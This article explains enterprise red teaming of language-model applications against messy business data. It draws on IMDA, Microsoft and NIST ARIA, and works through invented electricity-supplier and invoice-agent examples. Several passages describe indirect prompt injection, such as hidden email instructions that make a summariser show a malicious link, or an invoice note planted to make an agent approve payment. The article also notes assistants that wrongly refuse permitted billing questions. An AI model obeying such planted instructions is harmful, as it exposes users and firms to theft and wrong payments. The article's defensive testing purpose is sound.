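# Red teaming AI systems against messy real-world data before deployment: scope, methods and limits

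## What enterprise red teaming of AI systems covers

Red teaming an AI system means searching for ways it fails by imitating attackers or ordinary users, instead of scoring it on a fixed set of questions. Companies do this before they put a system into service. Many of the systems they now test run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce an answer, a summary or a next action from the text it receives. In business, that text is usually messy data, meaning inputs and records that are misspelt, incomplete, duplicated, outdated, contradictory, oddly formatted or untrusted. For example, customers misspell street names, two departments hold different addresses for the same supplier, and a price list from two years ago sits in the same folder as the current one.

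The term "red team" comes from American military exercises in the Cold War, in which a red team played the enemy and tried to beat the blue team's plan. Computer security specialists adopted the term for testing an organisation's systems by trying to break in as a real intruder would. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's AI Red Team grew out of the company's existing red teams in 2018 and at first looked mainly for conventional security holes and for inputs that fool older machine-learning models. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Microsoft began connecting language models to databases and software tools, and the team's work widened to include harmful content and failures that users run into by accident, though much of the vocabulary of red teaming still implies an enemy.

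### The parts of an application, and how each one fails

The application a company deploys includes more than a model. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual components: the model, its standing instructions (the "system prompt"), an external knowledge store, and filters on inputs and outputs. Many applications also have tools, which are software the model can call to look something up or change a record. A system in which the model chooses and carries out such actions is called an agent.

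Suppose an electricity supplier gives its customers an assistant that answers questions about their bills. Each part can let it down in its own way:

- The model writes the answer. It may add up three instalments wrongly, or invent a discount that the supplier has never offered.
- The instructions tell the model to discuss billing and nothing else. A customer reports that the meter is giving off sparks, and the assistant replies that it can only help with bills.
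- The retrieval step fetches documents for the model to answer from, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It finds last year's price list, because the title matches the question better than the title of this year's.
- A tool looks up the meter reading. The field is empty, the software turns the blank into a zero, and the assistant tells the customer that nothing is due.
- The input filter removes anything that looks like a telephone number, to protect privacy. It removes the meter number too, and the assistant can no longer find the account.

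In four of these cases, the model may have worked as its developer intended. The last three are also examples of brittle logic, which is behaviour that is correct only when the input follows a pattern that real records do not follow.

An assistant with this sort of fault can still give correct answers. If the supplier has not changed its prices, last year's list gives the right figure, and a tester who checks only the answers will pass the assistant until prices go up. IMDA therefore recommends two kinds of test. Output testing checks whether the answers from the application as a whole are acceptable. Component testing examines one part of the application, either by running it on its own or by comparing the results with it switched on and off. IMDA advises component testing even where the outputs look satisfactory, giving the example of an application that answers correctly after retrieving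 irrelevant documents.

### Why the deployer tests what the developer has tested

Companies that train large models test them at length, but AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons why deployers (the organisations that put the systems to use) still need to do their own testing, context and complexity. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched a pilot in February 2025 that paired organisations running generative AI applications with specialist testing firms.

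Whether a behaviour is acceptable depends on context. An invented fact is far less tolerable in a hospital than on an internal staff helpdesk. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a single model that helps one user with creative writing and summarises patient records for another. The developer cannot decide in advance how much error is too much, because that depends on a use the developer may never see.

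Complexity means that an application connects the model to existing data, processes and systems, and each connection can fail. Suppose a request passes through five parts, each of which handles 99 requests in 100 correctly. If errors are independent and no part corrects another's, about 95 requests in 100 come out right. Real systems don't fully meet these assumptions, since a filter may catch the model's mistake and one bad record may cause errors in several parts. But a developer's figure for the model alone covers only one of the five parts.

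The foundation has an interest in this argument, because one stated aim of its pilot was to help create a market for outside testing, but the argument does not depend on its authority. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose employer both builds models and sells applications, report that the same model can be open to very different attacks depending on the system around it. They add that a weakness found in the bare model may not exist in the finished product, and that testers who ignore the product's databases and filters will miss weaknesses in it.

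The developer's results are still useful. IMDA counts them as part of the evidence for judging how likely a given failure is, but it warns that fine-tuning, the further training that some deployers give a model on their own material, can weaken the safeguards the developer tested.

### Microsoft's scheme, with and without an attacker

Microsoft's team describes a failure using five elements so that others can reproduce and judge it. The system is the model or application under test. The actor is the person the testers imitate. The techniques are what the testers do in that role, and the team divides them into the broad stages of an attack, the methods used at each stage and the exact steps needed to repeat the attack. The weakness is whatever in the system makes the failure possible, and the impact is the resulting harm.

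Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant shows the user a malicious link instead of a plain summary. The table compares that case with one from the imaginary electricity supplier, where nobody intends any harm.

| Element | Hidden instructions in an email | Two records for one customer |
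|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that summarises email | Assistant that answers billing questions |
| Actor | Scammer | Customer who wants to know what to pay |
| Techniques | Send a message with instructions hidden in it | Ask for the amount due on an account that appears twice, under two tariffs |
| Weakness | The model does not reliably separate instructions from data | The assistant uses the first record it finds and does not mention the second |
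| Impact | Stolen data or malicious software, if the user follows the link | A wrong payment, which the supplier may never notice |

The right-hand column fits Microsoft's scheme because the actor need not be hostile. The team imitates both attackers and "benign users who encounter system failures unintentionally". Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that when an attacker and an innocent user receive the same harmful content, the innocent user's case is probably worse. They complain that most safety research still assumes an attacker and overlooks the many ways systems fail by accident.

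They also recommend planning an exercise backwards, from the impact to the routes that could lead to it. This suits messy data because a supplier that starts with "customers pay the wrong amount" will soon ask how many accounts appear twice, a question it might never reach if it started with a catalogue of attacks.

The scheme fits accidents less neatly than Microsoft suggests. Its stages and methods come from public catalogues of attacks where possible, so the entry for a distressed person talking to a chatbot lists the tactic as "Defense Evasion". It also sorts impacts into security, such as data theft, and safety, by which Microsoft means illegal or harmful content, and a wrong bill fits neither category. A wrong bill does fit the first of IMDA's five risks, "hallucination and inaccuracy". The other four are biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile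 prompts. A deployer worried about its records could combine Microsoft's five elements with IMDA's list of risks.

### Adversarial and benign probing

People use "red teaming" for rather different activities, which IMDA sorts partly by target. Security red teaming examines the whole technical stack for classic risks, such as a loss of integrity or availability, while content red teaming examines what the application produces. Trying to get into the server that holds a price list is security red teaming, and checking whether an old price list leads to a wrong answer is content red teaming. IMDA uses "red teaming" on its own to mean the content kind. This is a convenient way to divide the work, but harm can come from either side. In one of Microsoft's operations, the testers got in through an outdated video-processing component that had nothing to do with the model.

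IMDA also divides red teaming by intent into adversarial and benign probing, although many people consider red teaming adversarial by definition. Adversarial probing uses role play, pressure, disguised wording or a flood of text to push the application past its limits. Benign probing checks whether answers stay stable across harmless prompts and how the application handles confusing or unclear ones, often by simulating what real users do.

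Testing against messy data mostly covers benign use, where nobody is attacking the system, such as when a customer has two records or a clerk uploads a crooked scan. IMDA asks testers to vary their inputs by rewording prompts, asking questions outside the expected range and applying perturbations (controlled changes to an input, such as a spelling error, made to see whether the output changes). This differs somewhat from observing ordinary use. If a tester finds one invoice without a currency and makes forty more like it, the defect stays realistic but becomes far more common in the tests than in live use. Making such copies is an efficient way to find failures, but until testers know how often such invoices arrive, they can infer little from the share of failed tests about production risk (the frequency of failures in live use, weighted by the harm each does).

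Indirect prompt injection connects adversarial testing with testing on messy data. Someone hides instructions in a document, email or web page, and the system reads the page as data and then follows them, as in the email case above. The user means no harm and asks an ordinary question. The malicious instructions arrive with the data, by the same route as an outdated price list or a duplicate record, so a tester checking how retrieved documents can affect the application has to cover both planted instructions and ordinary data errors.

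Honest documents can have a similar effect by accident. A supplier's email that reads "please disregard the previous invoice and use the attached one" is ordinary correspondence with the form of an attack. An assistant would be unsafe if it obeyed every such sentence, but if it ignored them all it would pay the wrong invoice. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a language model given untrusted input may produce any output, and they expect defences to reduce the risk but not remove it. This assumption is severe but sensible for an application that can move money.

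A system that only staff use may still need testing against hostile documents, although testers commonly treat restricted access as a reason to test less. IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories, and suggests that hostile prompts could matter less there because only staff use it. This is fair for hostile users, but a chatbot for staff may well read letters and forms from outside, and restricting who uses it doesn't protect against hostile text in those documents.

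### Who tests, when, and what they leave out

Large companies may have their own red team. Microsoft's red team finds the risks, and its product teams, which have the resources, develop the fixes. The AI Verify Foundation's pilot required an outside tester that had neither built nor deployed the application. Smaller firms may test their own products with advice. IMDA describes how CREX, a start-up whose platform estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices, purchase records and electricity bills, evaluated its product with guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte. CREX ranked wrong emissions figures as its main risk, ahead of someone manipulating the system into reporting zero emissions, a ranking that seems right for a product that relies on other people's documents.

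Both kinds of team bring in outside experts to judge what they cannot. Microsoft's testers have used specialists to assess answers in fields where neither the testers nor an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's outputs) was reliable. IMDA suggests technical testers for attacks, subject experts for a known risk, and a mixture of people, including intended users, for open-ended searching. It also suggests including staff from customer support and the supply chain. These staff may be the most valuable testers for messy data because they know its specific faults, such as which supplier leaves out the date.

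IMDA places the main testing exercise after developers have built the application and added its safeguards, but before users get it, so that testers see the same thing users will. If the team then changes something, IMDA expects it to repeat the relevant tests. Testing should be more thorough when the stakes are higher, and IMDA suggests a short check with a small sample even where a risk looks minor. Testing this late has a drawback, because a fault in how the application reads its records takes more work to repair once everything else depends on it. IMDA acknowledges this in a note encouraging developers to think about safety at earlier stages.

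Red teaming normally excludes ordinary software testing, which IMDA says its tests complement but do not replace, and monitoring after release, which IMDA calls essential but treats as a separate task. The foundation's pilot also excluded prototypes and checks on whether a firm had followed its own procedures. IMDA's first version concentrates on applications that generate text and leaves much about agents to later editions, which is a large omission now that applications increasingly take actions as well as answer questions. Red teams also do not repair the bad records they find. They can show that duplicate accounts lead to wrong bills, but somebody else has to merge the accounts.

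### Legal duties to test

Little of this is compulsory yet. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against metrics set in advance, and to make them as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which comes close to a duty to cope with messy data. A firm that builds a high-risk application on a bought model and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider. A firm that only uses such a system must still ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. But an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, has postponed these duties. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems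 built into regulated products. American banks have long had guidance on model risk, and in April the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 text. It treats validation as sound practice, generally before first use and for vendors' models too, but it is not enforceable and excludes generative AI and agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, addressed those in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The law firm Steptoe, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), reports that the framework creates no new requirements, though under it a single validation may not suffice for systems whose outputs vary or whose underlying model changes. An American bank may therefore have to answer an examiner's questions about its testing, but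 neither document obliges it to red-team a language model application.

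## How it differs from academic evaluation

The EU's AI Act will require tests against preset metrics, which are closer to the way researchers evaluate models than to red teaming. Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. IMDA compares a benchmark to an exam with an answer sheet. Every model gets the same questions, so the scores are easy to rank. A red team changes its questions based on the answers it gets. If the electricity supplier's assistant mishandles an account with two tariffs, the tester will probably try one with three.

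| | Enterprise red teaming | Academic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find defects | Measure a quality and compare systems |
| Object | The whole application, or one of its parts | Usually the model |
| Data | The firm's own records and documents | A public or shared dataset |
| Procedure | Testers adapt each attempt to the last answer | Every system gets the same tasks |
| Source of the right answer | Company policy, checked records or expert judgement | An answer key or marking criteria fixed beforehand |
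| Decision that follows | Release, repair or restrict this application | Rank models, publish a finding or draw up a shortlist |

The people who write a benchmark also write its answer key, but a red team working with company records may not have one. If two departments hold different addresses for the same supplier, someone has to find out which is correct before anyone can mark the assistant's answer, and the best answer may be that the records conflict.

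Red teaming and academic evaluation also support different decisions. According to *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), benchmark results influence how organisations design, buy and oversee AI systems, but benchmarks rarely define what performance is adequate for a given purpose. The supplier can't decide whether to release its assistant from a score of 87 per cent alone, but it probably can if it finds that the assistant tells every customer with a blank meter reading that nothing is due.

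Companies use both red teaming and the methods of academic evaluation. IMDA explains how firms can build their own benchmarks. When Microsoft's red team checked an image generator for gender bias, the testers sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand, much as a researcher would have.

### The case against relying on fixed tests

One of the eight lessons that Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from their work at Microsoft is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined, but when models gain new abilities, nobody may yet know which harms to look for. Microsoft's testers wondered, for example, whether newer models were persuasive enough to run scams, so they connected one to speech software to demonstrate an automated voice scam.

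The other reason is context, which is also why deployers need to do their own testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no single set of benchmarks can fully assess a system's safety. They cite work by Raji and colleagues on the mistake of treating a good score on one dataset of images or sentences as proof of general "understanding".

For messy data, the argument from context is the stronger of the two. A wrong bill is a familiar harm that can be identified without a red team, but no public benchmark contains the supplier's duplicate accounts. IMDA's list of recommended public benchmarks has a similar gap. It covers factual knowledge, undesirable content and hostile prompts, but not data leaks or biased decisions, because what counts as either depends too much on the application.

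IMDA also notes that a few kinds of failure are common and a great many are rare. A well-designed fixed test covers the common ones, which IMDA calls the "known knowns". Catching the rare ones reliably would take a very broad set of questions, and somebody would still have to think of each one. IMDA therefore says a fixed test may be enough where the risks are foreseeable. Where a rare failure would be serious, it advises adding red teaming, and perhaps simulations that generate thousands of varied scenarios.

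Suppose the supplier writes test questions about blank readings, estimated readings and late payments. It may well forget the customer whose meter was replaced mid-month, making the latest reading lower than the previous one. A tester looking through real accounts might find that customer. But if the same people write the benchmark and do the red teaming, they are likely to overlook the same cases in both.

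Schwartz and colleagues note that most benchmarks use a single turn, but some use several. IMDA's claim that benchmarks handle only single questions and answers, and that long conversations need red teaming, is therefore too strong.

Once a tester has found the new-meter fault, the supplier can turn it into a small benchmark by writing thirty similar accounts and running them after every change. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend this use of red-team findings. IMDA did something similar after an exercise in late 2024, in which experts from nine Asian countries probed language models for cultural bias and produced data for new benchmarks.

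### What a fixed test provides

Academic evaluation allows comparisons between systems that a red team can't easily make. Suppose the supplier's testers find twelve faults in the current assistant and, a month later, five in a version built on a cheaper model. The new version may be better, or the testers may have had less time or fewer ideas. If the supplier puts the same 200 questions to both versions, it can at least rule out a difference in the questions as the reason for a change in the results.

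Other people can also repeat a fixed test if its authors publish the questions, the settings and the exact model version, but many don't. Schwartz and colleagues list unstable model versions and missing experimental detail among the obstacles to reproducing machine learning results.

A researcher can also record how the test questions were chosen. If the 200 questions are a random sample of last month's enquiries, the share that the assistant gets wrong is an estimate of its error rate for the whole month, with a calculable margin of error. The share of failures in red teaming supports no such estimate, as with the forty invoices that a tester made without a currency. Many benchmarks also lack a representative sample. Schwartz and colleagues criticise the use of college admission tests and professional exams to measure models, and neither is a sample of what a deployed system will receive.

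The other great advantage of academic work is that it is open to scrutiny. Anyone can inspect and criticise a public benchmark, whereas a company has little reason to publish its own product's faults. Even the results of publicly backed exercises can stay private. In October 2024 Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI evaluations, held a red-teaming exercise with an unnamed US government partner at a security conference in Virginia. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, describe the exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). The organisers drew the testers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online round, and four companies or other owners submitted models or applications. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the testers found 139 new ways to break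 the systems and that the results never became public.

A red team that never measures anything ends up with a list of failures and little idea of how often each one happens. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that testers who find a prompt that produces harmful content may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would have the same effect. Researchers who never look at real use can measure performance precisely on a task that nobody needs done.

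### Whether a score measures the right thing

Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what people take it to measure. The "construct" is the quality of interest, such as skill at repairing software, and the score is only evidence of it. A test can be perfectly reliable, meaning that it gives the same result whenever somebody repeats it, and still measure the wrong thing.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how validity can fail. Models try to fix reported faults from open-source software projects, and automated tests check whether the repairs work. Many people read the score as a measure of programming ability, but in an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found faulty tests, as well as problems that models had already seen in training.

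These two defects can distort the score in opposite directions. A faulty test may lower it by rejecting a correct repair that differs from the version the test was written to accept. A problem from the training data may raise it by letting the model reproduce a published repair from memory. Both can go unnoticed if the total looks plausible. OpenAI is not a neutral judge, since its own models compete on the benchmark, but outsiders can examine the problems and tests.

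Publishing a benchmark makes that sort of checking possible, but it also makes contamination likely, because developers train their models on text from the web. One remedy is to keep the test data secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that develops methods of measurement, started a programme that does this in July. NIST (2026) describes its AI Technology Evaluation as a closed testbed where developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data, with common metrics and scoring. But outsiders have to trust NIST that the hidden tasks are sound.

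A company's own records have the same advantage without any special arrangement, because a model is unlikely to have seen the supplier's invoices in training unless the supplier fine-tuned it on them.

But a test on private data can still be invalid. If the supplier tests an invoice reader on clean, typed invoices, the score only measures how well it reads invoices like those. IMDA wants test questions to resemble real use, so that a tool for medical documentation is tested on realistic clinical notes instead of multiple-choice questions. Yet it also treats messy data as an obstacle to testing. It notes that the available data may be incomplete, inconsistent or badly structured, and suggests generating artificial examples from a smaller set. This helps when data are scarce, but if the generator cleans up the records, the test will leave out faults that the application will have to handle.

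The number of faults a red team finds also has a validity problem, because it depends on the testers' skill and time as well as the state of the application. A short list doesn't prove that the product is sound, since the supplier may have hired inexperienced testers.

### Attacks in research and in practice

A similar objection applies to research on attacks, much of which concerns gradient-based methods. These use a model's internal values to calculate which changes to an input will push the output furthest toward what the attacker wants. They take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't allow.

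Apruzzese and colleagues compared academic research with what attackers actually do. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Apruzzese's team manually examined 100 web pages that had got past a machine-learning filter for phishing (fake pages that trick people into giving away passwords) and looked like deliberate attempts to fool it. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping the page, masking parts of it or stretching a logo, which required some knowledge of the field but no gradient calculations.

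Bullwinkel and colleagues report similar results from Microsoft's operations, where basic methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. They recommend that testers start with the basic methods. This evidence is limited, because the 100 pages all concern one type of filter and Microsoft's report summarizes experience without a controlled comparison. Gradient-based methods also still help show how badly a model can fail against a very capable attacker. But a model's resistance to them is a poor measure of the risk from attackers who use simple tricks such as stretching a logo.

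The finding is also useful for testing against messy data, since many of the simple tricks resemble ordinary accidents. A bad scanner crops a page, a rubber stamp covers half a letterhead, or a word processor stretches a logo. A red team that starts with simple tricks will therefore also cover some documents that were altered by accident.

### Attempts to combine the methods

Schwartz and colleagues want evaluators to look beyond a system's immediate output to what happens when people use it. A benchmark can show whether the supplier's assistant states the right amount, but not whether customers then pay it or whether call-centre staff stop checking bills because the assistant is usually right.

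In their proposal, the people affected by the system first help the evaluators decide what problem it should solve and what would count as an improvement. Red teaming then identifies failures, and field testing measures how often they occur in regular use. In a field test, hundreds or thousands of people use the system over several sessions under partly controlled conditions, and the evaluators record what it produces and what the users do next. Contamination is less of a concern than with a benchmark, because nobody can predict what so many users will type.

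*Reality Check* is a position paper and does not test its proposal. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators commonly see such work as slow and expensive, and that nobody has yet built the infrastructure for it. Volunteers in a field test bring their own spelling and misunderstandings, but they won't encounter problems in business data, such as duplicate accounts, unless the evaluators connect the system to a realistic copy of the company's records.

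NIST had by then tried such a combination in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Reva Schwartz is first author on both *Reality Check* and NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), so they aren't independent support for the idea. The plan sets out three levels of evaluation. Model testing uses prepared prompts to confirm what an application can do, red teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines how people interact with it in regular use.

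Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report on the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. There were three scenarios, and each stood in for a more serious risk:

- The TV guide had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information.
- The meal planner had to respect a user's diet and preferences. Ignoring them stood in for the risks of personalised systems, such as harmful bias.
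- The travel planner had to stick to facts. An invented landmark or an impossible route stood in for any false statement that a model makes with confidence.

An application could break its rules by withholding permitted information as well as by releasing prohibited information. This matters for business use, where an assistant also fails if it refuses to discuss a bill. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people from across the United States enrolled in the red teaming, which ran in September and October 2024.

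Expert annotators assessed 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the results into risk scores out of 10, where a higher score means more risk, and published three examples.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
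| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the three applications, because each had a different task. *Branching Out* (2025), a paper about the scoring method, adds that the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. Even comparisons within a row are rough, because only the red teaming and field testing scores include users' opinions.

Subject to those cautions, the travel planner and the TV guide looked safer on prepared prompts than with people, as critics of benchmarks would expect. The meal planner looked less safe on prepared prompts, perhaps because they were unusually hard. There were only eight, including requests for hamburgers for a vegetarian, for someone with coeliac disease and "the more raw, the better". People planning their own dinners may well have asked for something easier. A fixed test can evidently be harsher than ordinary use,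 and a deployer who looked only at the first column could reject a tolerable product as easily as accept a bad one.

The TV guide's overall score of 4.29 is easy to misread as the risk of leaking a plot, which would be a mistake about construct validity. The overall score equals the field-testing score, which averages the annotators' assessments with the users' ratings. Users gave the guide middling marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which raised the score, but its risk score for revealing spoilers was zero. The pilot supports the view of Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, who says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often insufficient to describe performance.

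The annotators also could not always tell whether an application had broken its rules. In the assessments that NIST lists as non-calibrated, they were unsure in 111 of 741 cases. The pilot's rules were simple ones about spoilers, recipes and routes, and none of its three scenarios included company records. Annotators would probably be unsure more often about a bill that depends on two conflicting records.

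NIST appears to have published no ARIA results since the pilot's scores. In June 2026 the programme's web page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed materials only from the pilot, and in September NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of the same type. NIST has also drafted a more general framework and took comments on it until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives, so a deployer would have to decide whether to include its worst records.

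## Data conditions that expose brittle logic, and how to test for them

A deployer that includes its worst records in a test needs to know what can be wrong with them. People sorted bad data into types long before language models existed. *SARC-DQ* (2026), a paper on checking data while an agent is running, cites a 2003 taxonomy of dirty data and an international standard on data quality for analytics and machine learning. A tester also needs to know why each type makes an application fail, because the cause of a failure determines where to look for it.

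A wholesaler wants an agent to approve its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the order, the delivery note and the agreed prices, and either approves the payment or holds the invoice for a clerk. The wholesaler and all its figures are invented for this example.

### Text, formats and codes

Surface noise includes typing errors, scanning errors and mixed languages. A language model can often work out a misspelt word from the words around it, so "delivrey charge" rarely causes trouble. The software around the model handles such errors less well. If a scanner reads the m in "Hartmann" as an r and an n, a database search for "Hartrnann" won't find the supplier. In the simulated shop records of *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), an agent used corrupted names and categories as exact search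 keys and missed the records it needed. Errors in numbers are harder to spot than errors in words, since a price of 1,300 that a scanner reads as 1,800 still looks plausible. Mixed languages cause trouble when a filter covers only one of them. If it searches for "credit note" and the supplier writes "Gutschrift", the wholesaler may pay a sum that the supplier owes it.

A value in an ambiguous format has two valid readings, so software seldom reports an error. The date 04/07/2026 is 4 July in London and 7 April in New York, "1.250" is either one and a quarter or one thousand two hundred and fifty, and a dollar sign may mean Singapore dollars. If the wholesaler's agreed prices rose on 1 June, an agent that reads 4 July as 7 April will compare the invoice with the old price. *RADAR* (2025), a benchmark of imperfect tables, has examples in which the same weight appears as "22 lbs", "22 pounds"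 and a bare 22. The bare number is clear only to a reader who knows the rest of the column is in pounds.

The model has to infer what undocumented codes mean. Status 7 in the wholesaler's accounts may mean "in dispute, do not pay", and perhaps only one accountant remembers this. A changed table layout can also cause errors, because software that finds values by their position may read the wrong column. If a supplier swaps the columns for quantity and unit price, the software reads 12 boxes at £40 as 40 boxes at £12. The total is £480 either way, so a test that checks only the total will pass.

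TechTarget's *What enterprises are getting wrong about AI data readiness* attributes incompatible formats to old systems that separate departments still run. The article relies on quotations from software vendors that sell fixes for such problems. But *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes company data in much the same way, and it bases its benchmark on a study of firms in six industries that are building agents to answer questions from their data.

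### Missing, duplicate and conflicting records

A missing value does the most damage when software replaces it with a plausible one, such as a zero for a blank meter reading. *RADAR* also includes placeholders such as -1 and 9999. A program that averages delivery times in days will count 9999 as 27 years. When a whole document is missing, the model may fill the gap from what it learned in training. IMDA describes KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's Government Technology Agency that removes facts from a knowledge base one at a time and checks whether the model still answers questions about them.

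Duplicate records can cause errors in any software that counts records or stops at the first match. If the supplier Hartmann has two accounts, the agent may look for earlier payments under one, miss a payment under the other and pay the same invoice twice. When records contradict each other, somebody has to decide which source takes precedence. Tim Bond of the data-integration firm Adeptia, quoted by TechTarget, says a company should settle this before it connects an AI system. Otherwise, the system's answer may depend on which record the search returns first.

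An outdated document was correct when written, and nothing in it looks faulty. *AgentCheck* (2026), which presents a workbench for testing agents with faulty tool responses, tested five agents by asking for India's current population and having the tool return the 2011 census figure. Two agents noticed the year and gave the latest figure, while the other three presented the old one as current.

A tool that crashes or refuses access usually returns an error code that a program can react to. Stale, contradictory, irrelevant and empty results come without an error code. *AgentCheck* found that every agent it tested did worst on these results, so testing what happens when the database is down covers the easier part of the problem.

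### Documents that compete for the model's attention

Retrieval software commonly converts each passage into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to passages with similar meanings, and then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Two contracts that differ only in the discount get almost identical numbers, so slightly rewording the question can change which contract the model receives.

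Near-identical documents also cause false alarms in testing. IMDA warns that a tester who writes a question from one document cannot assume that document is the only correct source. If the system retrieves another document that answers the question equally well, the test will wrongly mark the retrieval as a failure.

A moderate amount of irrelevant material is a smaller problem than missing material. According to IMDA, models tend to be good at picking out the relevant passages, so a developer should first make sure that retrieval finds everything needed. If the answers are still poor, the model may be receiving too much material. A long attachment to an invoice can contain a second price or an old total, which the model may use by mistake. Long documents can cause errors even when every page is relevant, because some applications cut off text beyond a fixed limit and an invoice's amount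 due is often on the last page.

### Unusual cases, vague requests and planted instructions

Developers write rules and instructions with common cases in mind, so rare ones may fall outside them. Ordinary cases can too after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Suppose the agent sends every invoice above 50,000 to a manager without checking the currency. This works until the wholesaler starts buying from Vietnam, where 50,000 dong is worth about two US dollars. Every Vietnamese invoice then goes to the manager, even though the records contain no errors.

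Users' requests can also be vague. A clerk might write "approve the usual one from Hartmann" when three Hartmann invoices are open, and the agent can either ask which one or pick one itself. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tests agents with both defective user requests and defective tool results. Testers need both because an agent can pick the wrong invoice even when the database is correct.

The list should also include planted instructions, because a supplier can write anything in an invoice's notes field, and the agent has to read that field for genuine delivery details and corrections.

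### From the harm to a set of test invoices

Microsoft's red team advises testers to plan backwards from the harm. For the wholesaler, the main harm is paying money it doesn't owe. Holding a valid invoice is less harmful, since it takes a clerk ten minutes and may annoy the supplier. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which includes a similar task with 60 scored supplier invoices, also treats a missed fault as the more serious error.

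The tester then samples real records. Invoices should come from the inbox, not the archive, because clerks correct many of them before filing. Logs and old emails supply the vague requests. Suppose the wholesaler goes through 1,000 consecutive invoices and finds 200 with an ambiguous date, 80 with a misread supplier's name, 10 without a currency and 5 that duplicate an earlier invoice. The tester can later use these counts to judge how much each failure matters in practice. Researchers who compare defects often deliberately ignore how often each one occurs naturally. In the simulated shop records, for example, they put every type of noise into 25 per cent of the records, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't measure how often a real shop meets each type.

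IMDA suggests a test set of at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases where the risk is higher. It also recommends including both common inputs and those where a mistake would be serious, and running a small trial before the full test. The wholesaler takes 200 invoices, and its clerks correct every defect, then decide that the agent should approve 150 and hold 50 because of a wrong price or quantity, which is about the usual proportion.

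### One defect at a time

The tester now runs the 200 clean invoices, then puts a single defect into all of them and runs them again. The tester returns to the clean set before trying the next defect, because if two things changed at once, nobody could tell which had caused a wrong decision. IMDA gives the same advice for bias tests, such as changing only the applicant's gender on a CV. *RADAR* also starts from clean tables and uses code to insert the defects.

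Each defect needs its own expected result. *AgentNoiseBench* keeps its tasks solvable after adding noise, so a failure can't be due to an impossible task. A business also has to test cases the agent cannot solve, because it will receive such records in practice. If an invoice has no currency and the wholesaler's policy is to ask the supplier, the correct result is to hold the invoice.

| Version of the 200 invoices | Correct result | Held needlessly | Approved wrongly |
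|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Approve 150, hold 50 | 3 | 3 |
| Misread letter in supplier's name | Same as clean | 31 | 3 |
| Day and month ambiguous | Same as clean | 12 | 7 |
| Currency missing | Hold all 200 | 0 | 46 |
| Duplicate of a paid invoice | Hold all 200 | 0 | 64 |
| Old price list beside the current one | Same as clean | 11 | 13 |
| Quantity and unit price columns swapped | Same as clean | 14 | 3 |
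| Twenty irrelevant pages attached | Same as clean | 5 | 4 |
| Planted instruction to approve | Same as clean | 3 | 9 |

*Invented results for the wholesaler's agent.*

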